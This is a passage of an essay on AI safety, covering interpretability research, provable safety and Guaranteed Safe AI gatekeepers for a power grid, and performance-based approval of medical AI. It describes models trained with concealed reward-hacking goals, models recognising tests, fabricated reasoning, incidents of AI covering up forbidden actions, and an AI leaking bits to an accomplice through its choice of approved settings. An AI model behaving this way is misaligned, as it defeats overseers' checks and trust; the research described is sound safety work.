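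When attention is held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so researchers can calculate how much each earlier feature adds. An *attribution graph* shows the result, with a node for each active feature and an arrow wherever one feature raises or lowers another. Researchers remove the weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress a feature in the original model while it runs and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

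### The state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The answer alone can't show whether Haiku did the same or had memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

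In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which pushes the model towards naming one. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin". The graph also has arrows directly from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before testing them on the real Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California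 ones in the original Dallas sentence, Haiku completed it with "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence that the Texas step is real, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the answer Sacramento. It is weaker evidence that the graph is complete. The technique also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment, because it holds part of the network fixed. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output.

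This was one of their successes. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The labels also leave out detail. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with Dallas. When the method works, a practised researcher can usually get the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting follow-up tests.

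The treatment of attention is a serious gap, since a graph that takes the attention pattern as given can't explain why the model attends where it does. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, made some progress on this in a preliminary study of Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. They traced much of the drop to a single refusal feature that turned the model's attention away from the correct answer, and suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

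### Looking for a planted goal

Amodei wants to find goals that a model conceals, which is much harder than finding its representation of Texas. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have such a goal. During training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a model's answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model fictional documents about quirks in how reward models score answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They trained it to exploit these quirks and penalised it for mentioning them.

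Lindsey and colleagues examined this model and found a feature that represented the quirks. It was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same text without conversation formatting. The model also tended to add a verse about its own poem, a quirk described in its training text but which it had not been trained to exploit. Suppressing the features related to the quirks cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

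That is impressive, but the search was easier than a real audit would be. The researchers knew what Marks's team had planted and had trained their dictionary on data that included the fictional documents. And when the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, most of the influence came from a separate habit that bypassed the goal features. Amodei describes a fairer test in which one team planted a fault and several others had to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

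The graphs can also contradict a model's own account of its work. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a calculation that it couldn't do and a suggested answer, it wrote out steps that led to that answer. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. Still, the researchers warned against treating the method as ready for safety audits. They thought that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because there was a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

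### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers have nevertheless begun to use interpretability evidence when they decide whether to release a model. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment. The company's recent system cards, which it publishes with new models to describe how it tested them, all include such evidence.

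Much of this work has concerned whether models can tell they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave after release. In 2025 Anthropic studied this in a Claude Sonnet model using *steering*, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting it, as in the Texas swap. Researchers can weaken the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed out that simple steering did better here than more complex methods.

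Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with a new tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The tool consists of two copies of a model trained together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. Because the training rewards descriptions for accurate reconstruction rather than truth, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by independent methods.

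Such findings form part of the overall case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of the report's claims is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general. Anthropic bases this claim on four things: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately harmful training, and an analysis of how it trained these particular models. It acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The scan therefore contributes to the decision, but it is far from being the independent pass mark that Amodei described.

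With 2027 less than a month away, it would be an overstatement to say that interpretability can reliably detect most model problems. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, but now concentrates more on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less.

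Real incidents give developers another reason to understand their models. In 2025 Amodei knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world scenarios. By late 2026, Lindsey could cite cases in which Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators need to know whether the model was pursuing a harmful goal or was confused, because a developer would respond very differently to each. Interpretability is well suited to this work because investigators already know which event they need to explain.

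The tools have also changed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, a technique that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It uses only a single linear map at each layer and does not try to describe how all the model's parts connect.

### Training a network that is easier to read

Developers could train a less tangled network instead of untangling a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, eventually leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept across many neurons.

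The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task, freezing everything else at its average activation. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary, dense networks that predicted text equally well. Deleting them severely damaged performance, so the models did depend on them.

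One task is to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow every step. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote. A second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head later in the network uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

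Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues saw that the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. They predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did. Long nested lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. This is the kind of benefit Amodei hopes for, because the researchers found a failure by understanding the mechanism rather than by trying inputs until one caused an error.

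Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues concluded that training a frontier model this way is infeasible. They hope instead to build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for the same patterns in larger dense ones. They have also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other quotation mark.

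*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the individual weights left in sparse models have a meaning that people can state, which is not true of dense models. If the finding about sparse models holds for larger networks, it would also help with verification, since a simpler mechanism may allow a shorter proof. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

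### How much to expect

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025 he explained in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* why he had changed his mind. He agrees that a model can fake its behaviour more easily than its internal computation. But he thinks people who favour interpretability for this reason hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. The dictionaries used to break a model's activations into features leave errors, superposition makes the results less clear, and an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it.

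His readers argued over that last point. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for more like 20 to 50% of the small pieces they try to explain. That seems to me a decisive answer for now, though it wouldn't be if the figure were much higher.

Nanda would still use interpretability as one of several imperfect checks. Suppose behavioural tests miss one deceptive model in 10 and an internal inspection misses half. If the misses are independent, only one deceptive model in 20 gets past both. If the inspection misses every deceptive model that the tests miss, it adds nothing. Interpretability is therefore most useful when it fails for different reasons from the other checks, which is why Amodei wants to keep interpretability out of training.

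In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. Introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin summed up Nanda's opinion as being that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a convert to *probes*, which he described as simple, boring and effective. A probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It can flag a request for a weapon, for example, without anyone knowing how the model would have answered it.

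Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the model's design. With later design improvements and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata believes people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, and could study networks directly without a dictionary.

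The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that the work had particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, dictionaries and their errors would matter much less, which would remove one of Nanda's reasons for pessimism. Proving that something is absent would still be difficult, because a harmful plan could arise from many neurons that each look harmless.

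A more modest reply is that interpretability is worth requiring even if it isn't conclusive. Amodei wrote that the race between interpretability and AI capabilities was not all-or-nothing, and that each advance in interpretability makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. Nanda could accept this, since his pessimism is mainly about systems far more capable than people, and he allows that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he can't foresee.

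They differ more on what a developer should do while the tools remain unreliable. If understanding a model is a condition of deploying it, a developer who doesn't understand it has to wait. In September 2026 Amodei came closer to accepting this in a new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, but that he had since changed his mind because AI systems were getting better at building their successors and a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls the essay a real reversal. Amodei also conceded that when Anthropic reports on its own models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", and argued for outside evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal on such evaluators by 15 December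 2026. By 15 January 2027 it is due to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or its reasons for not making one.

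## The view that powerful AI should act only under a proof of safety

Amodei wants people to understand a model before they deploy it, and he has to trust developers to report what they find. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, would prefer not to depend on people's understanding of the model or on developers' reports. In 2023 they proposed that a powerful AI system should have to supply a proof that its next action is safe, and that secure hardware should check the proof before the system acts. The system could not prove something false, however intelligent it was.

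They concede that nobody could be expected to follow a proof about something as complicated as a large language model, but argue that people would only need to understand the specification and the proof checker. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

### Programs that carry proofs

The proposal builds on *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. The supplier of a program sends a proof along with it. The recipient's computer checks the proof with its own checker and runs the program only if the proof shows that the program meets the recipient's specification.

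Suppose a computer holds a list of 100 items, numbered 0 to 99, and the specification forbids reading anything outside the list. A program takes any whole number, divides it by 100 and reads the item whose number is the remainder. The one-line proof that this is safe is that a remainder after division by 100 is always between 0 and 99. If a hacker changes the 100 in the program to 101, the remainder can be 100, which is outside the list. The old proof no longer fits the changed program, so the computer does not run the program. Someone who receives a program doesn't need to know who wrote it or why.

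Necula's method originally covered fairly simple properties like this one. Tegmark and Omohundro think it can cover much more complex ones now that machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to discover.

Proof-carrying code does not protect against attackers who can use a computer that runs any program. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want *provably compliant hardware*, chips and machines that run a program only if it comes with a valid proof. They would also govern physical actions with *provable contracts*, rules that secure hardware enforces before a device acts. A further layer of contracts would control changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

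They describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was harmless to people, and data centres would not run uncertified software in its place. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones would also require proofs. The attackers would have to defeat all of these barriers.

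Tegmark and Omohundro would apply provable safety first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Some of the rules would be simple, such as requiring a chip to stop working outside a permitted area or whenever a regulator stops sending it digital tokens. To people who think it is too early to work on provable safety, they answer that such rules can be written without defining "harm to humans". Their approach does require makers of powerful hardware everywhere to adopt the same standard, and the hardware must resist tampering by an adversary who may be cleverer than its designers.

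### Turning what a network learns into ordinary software

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy under this scheme will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model look far too messy to verify. They call this the controversial part of their vision. Developers would use neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then convert these into conventional software with proofs attached.

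They argue that converting a network into ordinary code need not make the system worse. Training works well on a network because its output changes smoothly with its weights, so an algorithm can improve it a little at a time, which isn't possible with a Python program. But that advantage matters only during learning. Once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code may run it just as efficiently.

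This assumes that what the network has learned can be written as a program of manageable size. That is almost certainly true if it has learned to sort a list, but the knowledge needed to hold a conversation may consist of millions of small regularities that have no shorter description.

A neural network might convert what it has learned into code by writing the code itself, much as physicists can write down how objects fall even though their brains are black boxes. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AI about as capable as a person could do this for most of what it knows, and that by then it might be too late. They propose instead that a second AI use mechanistic interpretability to examine the network and translate what it finds into code. Current methods fall well short of this because they explain a network's mechanisms only partially, and a partial explanation isn't enough to write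 a program that replaces the mechanism.

Tegmark (2025) was more optimistic in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He pointed out that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into software. He conjectured that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting its knowledge as verified code. The idea is appealing, but a comparison between cats and people is weak evidence for it.

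Even if Tegmark is right, some knowledge will probably remain in the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother. It treats the loss as a form of capability reduction, which may be good for safety. The loss would not matter for steering a rocket, but it might remove most of what made the network useful as a general assistant.

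Researchers have made faster progress on having AI write both a new program and a proof that it meets a human-written specification, which Tegmark calls *vericoding*. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested off-the-shelf language models on 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, which automates much of the proof; 44% in Verus, a tool for checking Rust programs; and 27% in Lean, where the proof has to be spelled out. The best results on the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

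The problems differed between Dafny, Verus and Lean, so the percentages don't show how much harder one language is than another. *AlgoVeri* (2026) used the same 77 classical algorithms in all three, and the success rates were 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. These results come from models of late 2025 and early 2026. AI has since become much better at formal proof, so the low figures don't reflect what is possible now. But both benchmarks gave the AI a finished specification. Specifications still have to be written however good AI gets at proving theorems, and Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of that step, with AI assistance.

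### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

The subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. Their main argument for this claim starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. If a statement holds in every situation that a set of axioms allows, the completeness theorem guarantees that there is a proof of the statement from those axioms. (Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem is a different result.)

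If the axioms describe a computer, and the statement that it never does some harmful thing has no proof, then the statement must fail in some situation that fits the description. Even the largest computer has only a finite number of states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a real way to make the computer misbehave. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it, and a malicious one will use it. People therefore need technology for which a safety proof exists.

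The step from "no proof exists" to "a violation exists" is sound, provided the description specifies exactly how the computer works. For a finite machine, this step hardly requires Gödel's completeness theorem, because one could in principle check every state the machine can reach. The completed list would either prove that none of those states is harmful or show how the machine could reach one that is.

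But the list may be impossibly long. A device with 300 bits of memory, less than a line of text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Often there is a shortcut, as with the bank's scoring formula, where a single subtraction covered every applicant, but Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee one. Engineers who fail to find a proof don't know whether their system is unsafe, or safe for reasons that nobody could ever write down.

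Tegmark and Omohundro note that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, and they hope that AI will make the search manageable by splitting a proof into parts. If each symbol in a proof can take two values, there are about a trillion candidates 40 symbols long, but only about two million in total for two separate proofs of 20 symbols each. This helps when a problem splits neatly, as is often the case with well-organised software, but not when a system's safety depends on all its parts together.

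The other half of the argument also has a gap, because a violation can exist that nobody will ever find. For example, a lock might open for anyone who enters a secret key of 256 random bits. The claim "the lock never opens for a stranger" is false, since a stranger might guess the key. But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a machine that tried a trillion every second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years to try them all.

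Tegmark and Omohundro want their provable contracts to check cryptographic signatures, which someone could forge with an extremely lucky guess. They also cite theoretical cryptography as the model for proofs about hardware. Cryptographers usually prove that breaking a system would be about as hard as solving some mathematical problem, and then assume that the problem is hard. They rarely prove that a break is impossible.

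There is still good reason to be suspicious of ordinary software, even though the theorem doesn't show that a system without a known safety proof is doomed. A calculation shows why guessing is hopeless with the lock, but for most programs the only evidence that nobody can find a flaw is that nobody has found one yet. That means little if an adversary is much more capable than anyone who has looked.

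The lock also has a safety property that people *can* prove. If the key is random and someone gets *k* different guesses, the chance of opening the lock is at most *k*/2²⁵⁶. This is weaker than a guarantee that no one will ever guess the key, but it is true and enough for the owner. Tegmark and Omohundro include proofs that bound the probability of a bad outcome among the tools that researchers should develop.

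### Guaranteed Safe AI and its levels

Bounds on probability are central to Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out in 2024. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, recalls in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that when several of the researchers met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, they noticed how far their separate plans had converged.

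Dalrymple and colleagues define Guaranteed Safe AI as a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Every member of the family has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which of those effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

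One can write a typical guarantee as

P*w*(the outcome violates the specification) ≤ ε, for every *w* in *W*

Here *W* is a set of world models, P*w* is the probability according to one of them, and ε is the largest risk people are willing to accept. Using a set lets designers account for what they don't know. If they can't tell how likely a storm is, they can include models that give it different probabilities and require the bound to hold in all of them.

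Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro's original plan, this framework doesn't require converting a neural network into ordinary code, as long as something verifies the network's outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would offer if developers managed to build it. World models have six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, at least not explicitly |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
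| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | No particular model, because the guarantee covers all possible worlds |

The program that reads from a list comes close to Level 5, far-fetched as that level sounds, because its proof holds whatever number the outside world supplies. A guarantee about a power station has to depend on what the outside world is like.

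The scale for specifications runs from 0, meaning no safety specification, to 7, meaning one that captures everything people might want in every context. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, but a guarantee can be useful with a much simpler one, such as a limit on the current in a cable.

Verifiers range from those that provide no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to those that provide formal proof. Nora Ammann, another co-author, distinguishes between the upper levels of this scale in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Levels 6 and 7 provide proofs that an estimate will become correct if the computation runs long enough, and levels 8 and 9 provide proved bounds.

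The definition excludes any design that has no specification or whose verifier only runs tests. It also excludes level 0 for world models, which ignores the issue, but allows level 5, where the proof covers every world. A level 1 simulator could supply the required mathematical description, but the rigorous guarantee would then be about a black box that may be wrong. Ammann wants world models that people can audit, which in practice means level 3 or above.

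### Three strengths of guarantee

Critics sometimes object that nobody can prove a complex AI system will never cause harm. Ammann replies that certainty and a rough estimate are not the only options.

A *yes-or-no proof* shows that a statement is true, for instance that two parts of a machine will never run at the same time. It suits many properties of software and simple interlocks, where designers can rule out the bad event entirely.

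A *sound bound* is a proved limit on a probability. Ammann's example is a guarantee that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of getting hotter than 15°C while it operates. The true chance may be far lower, because the proof only has to establish that, according to the world model, it can't be higher than 1%.

A *convergence proof* is weaker, because it shows only that a calculation would approach a correct answer with unlimited computing time. For example, a program might estimate the risk of a blackout by simulating a series of possible futures, each made by changing a detail of the last. After a million steps, it may still not have reached the futures in which two power lines fail together. Its estimate would then be too low, and nothing in the output would reveal the omission. More computation makes the estimate more trustworthy, but no one ever knows whether the program has run for long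 enough.

A developer could truthfully advertise any of these as a mathematical guarantee. Anyone relying on such a guarantee should ask which kind it is, because a convergence proof doesn't justify switching on a power plant today.

### A power-grid plan at the gatekeeper

A *gatekeeper* puts these components between an AI system and the equipment it would control. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme on the idea and names electricity grid balancing as a possible use (ARIA (2024)).

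Suppose that a town gets its electricity from a wind farm, a small gas plant and a power line that can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). The line supplies whatever the other two don't:

load on the line = demand − wind − gas

The world model predicts that over the next hour demand will stay between 105 and 115 MW and wind power between 10 and 25 MW, with at most a one-in-a-million chance that either leaves its range. The safety specification requires the load on the line to stay at or below 100 MW.

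**Proposal.** The AI system, a large neural network, suggests leaving the gas plant off because that is cheapest.

The world model predicts the range of possible loads. With midrange demand and wind, the load would be 110 − 17.5 = 92.5 MW, which is fine. With the highest demand and the least wind, it would be 115 − 10 = 105 MW.

**Check.** The verifier looks for a proof that the load stays within the limit. There isn't one, because 105 is more than 100.

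The gatekeeper rejects the plan and can return the case in which it fails. The AI system then proposes running the gas plant at 10 MW. The load can now reach at most 115 − 10 − 10 = 95 MW, so the proof succeeds. A proof checker confirms it, and the gatekeeper sends the plan to the grid. The chance of an overload during the hour is at most one in a million, according to the world model.

**Monitoring.** Sensors check the real grid against the model. Halfway through the hour, the wind drops and the wind farm produces only 8 MW. The line is still safe, since even the highest expected demand would put only 97 MW on it. But the guarantee no longer applies, because the model assumed the wind would not drop this low.

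A simpler fallback controller takes over. It raises the gas plant's output further and, if that isn't enough, disconnects some customers according to a fixed rule. It wastes fuel, but engineers understand it well enough to trust it.

The gatekeeper refused the plan because the proof has to cover the worst case in the range of conditions. The plan would have worked in typical conditions, and a tester who tried it a few times in those conditions would probably have approved it.

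This caution costs money. If the designers were unsure about the wind and allowed for anywhere from 0 to 25 MW of wind power, the gas plant would have to run at 15 MW or more even on a breezy day. Ammann accepts this cost. A world model can be vague as long as it is *sound*, meaning that what really happens always falls within what the model allows. It is a much harder question whether anyone can build sound models of complicated surroundings.

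Risk also accumulates over time. A limit of one in a million per hour allows a risk of up to about 0.9% over a year of 8,760 hours. People would have to decide whether that is acceptable for an overloaded line, and the framework is meant to make such decisions explicit.

An hour may also be too long to verify. Ammann suggests an arrangement called *black-box simplex*, in which the verifier only has to show that the backup controller could still keep the line safe, not that the AI's whole plan is safe. Suppose the load can rise by at most 4 MW a minute, and the backup needs a minute to take effect, after which it can hold the load steady. The backup can then keep the line safe from any starting load up to 96 MW. If the load is 92 MW or less, the AI system may stay in charge for another minute, because the load will be at most 96 MW when that minute ends. Above 92 MW, the gatekeeper has to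 switch to the backup straight away.

With this arrangement, nobody has to verify the network over long periods. Safety then depends on the backup controller, which needs its own proof, and on the sensors. The arrangement also works only if a safe backup exists. A grid operator can fall back on burning more gas, but it is harder to say what the safe default would be for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

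A capable AI system might misuse even approved plans. If the gatekeeper would accept any of 1,024 settings for the gas plant, the system could use its choice to send ten bits of information to an accomplice watching the grid. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. If the specification requires the lowest gas output that keeps the line within its limit, the answer has to be 5 MW, because 115 − 10 − 5 = 100. The AI system can only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where requiring a unique answer is impractical, designers can limit the number of acceptable ones.

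No such gatekeeper runs a national grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* is a research project on coordinating large numbers of small devices connected to the grid. Its goals include developing test problems and a software platform, and extending the platform to the gatekeeper workflow. Building the world models currently takes a lot of expert labour. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed this up, as they already help programmers, while people continue to audit the models. ARIA likewise expected commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway, so it cancelled a plan to fund its own machine-learning team (ARIA (2025)).

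### Why its supporters won't settle for testing

Everyone who holds this view wants developers to keep testing, but they argue that passing tests is necessary for safety and not sufficient. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence."

A thousand passed tests are some evidence that a system is safe. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.3% after a thousand tests. To support the failure rate of one in a million that Goldhaber suggests for power infrastructure, a developer would need around three million tests without a failure.

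The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the system will face later. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann gives two reasons why they may not. A deceptive system could hide its faults from testers, as Amodei also fears. And a powerful system will change the world it operates in, so it will soon meet conditions that didn't exist during testing. More tests of the same kind don't solve either problem.

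Attackers make things worse because they look for the case that fails rather than picking cases at random. Tegmark and Omohundro cite research showing that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, the right prompt can still bring it out. Once a model's weights are leaked or published, attackers can keep searching as long as they like.

Ammann compares AI to bridge building. She says that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years, but engineers can now show that a given bridge has only a tiny probability of collapsing under a given load. They do this by combining a theory of how bridges behave with tests of materials. The comparison supports the use of explicit models, but AI developers lack an equivalent to the decades of collapses and the science of materials that bridge engineers could learn from. An AI system, unlike a bridge, may also look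 for gaps in the calculations used to show that it is safe.

Proofs are also politically attractive because two companies or governments that distrust each other could each run a checker on the same proof instead of relying on the other's account of its tests. Ammann adds that cryptographic methods could let one side show that its system has a property without revealing the system's details.

### Where a proof is the wrong tool

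Ammann doesn't claim that Guaranteed Safe AI can cover everything. It suits areas that scientists understand well and where small disturbances don't quickly grow into large ones, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is poorly suited to problems whose outcome depends on what particular individuals do. Nobody can predict how one lonely person will react to a message, for example, whereas a grid operator can predict the demand of a million households quite accurately.

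For the same reason, she doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots. Conversation can be about anything, and no one has a mathematical definition of a harmful sentence. A gatekeeper could enforce a ban on certain words, but a chatbot could still tell a persuasive lie without using any of them.

Ammann describes the approach as a high-security container from which people can still extract useful work. It doesn't try to give an AI system good goals. A system that would cause a blackout if it could keeps that disposition behind the gatekeeper, so the protection lasts only while all its routes to the outside world pass through the check. Ammann intends the proposal for systems dangerous enough to help someone cause large-scale harm, but she offers no guarantee against systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

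Within that band, she hopes that many narrow applications will together have a broad effect. Verified software could give hackers far fewer ways to break in, and verified controls could protect water supplies and transport against threats from people and from AI systems outside any gatekeeper. Tegmark's group, for example, has begun trying to verify the messaging app Signal.

Ammann presents all this as one part of a portfolio, so she can leave chatbots to other safety methods. That is harder for Tegmark, because if powerful AI may act only under a proof, and nobody can write the specification for open-ended conversation, then the most powerful chatbots have to stay off the market. He accepts this, and in his 2025 talk he urged developers not to deploy their most powerful future networks, but to use them to write software that people can verify.

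## The view that neither explanation nor proof should be the requirement

Tegmark would keep the most powerful chatbots off the market because nobody can prove them safe, and a strict right to explanation would keep out a credit model that nobody can explain. Many people think these are the wrong reasons to reject a system. Some would accept any system that performs well enough in trials. Others want the developer to list the ways a system could cause a disaster and argue, with evidence, that each is unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) rather than require proof that it is safe, because they think it is too likely to end in disaster.

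### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Writing about medicine in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued for relying on performance. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still can't say with confidence why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that hospitals should treat diagnostic AI the same way, letting doctors use a system whose computation nobody can follow if careful trials show that it is more accurate than the alternatives.

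Explanations also have a poor record in medicine, where plausible ones have made people more confident than they should have been. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Researchers had reasons to expect beta-carotene to prevent lung cancer, but in a trial among people at high risk, those who took it with retinol had more cancers and more deaths.

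Doctors are partly black boxes themselves, since they adjust treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses without being able to say exactly how. A hospital harms patients if it rejects an accurate black-box model for a readable one that misses more cancers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

London would still regulate these systems closely. A regulator would approve each one for a particular task, as it approves a drug for a particular illness. Developers would test it on data from several places, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

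A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia is a hard case for this view. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it was more accurate than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

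London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that nobody had validated it for the different task of deciding who needs care. That is true, but somebody has to notice that the tasks differ. A trial might have revealed the problem only after asthmatic patients had died, while people who could read the model saw it beforehand.

### Breast screening in Sweden

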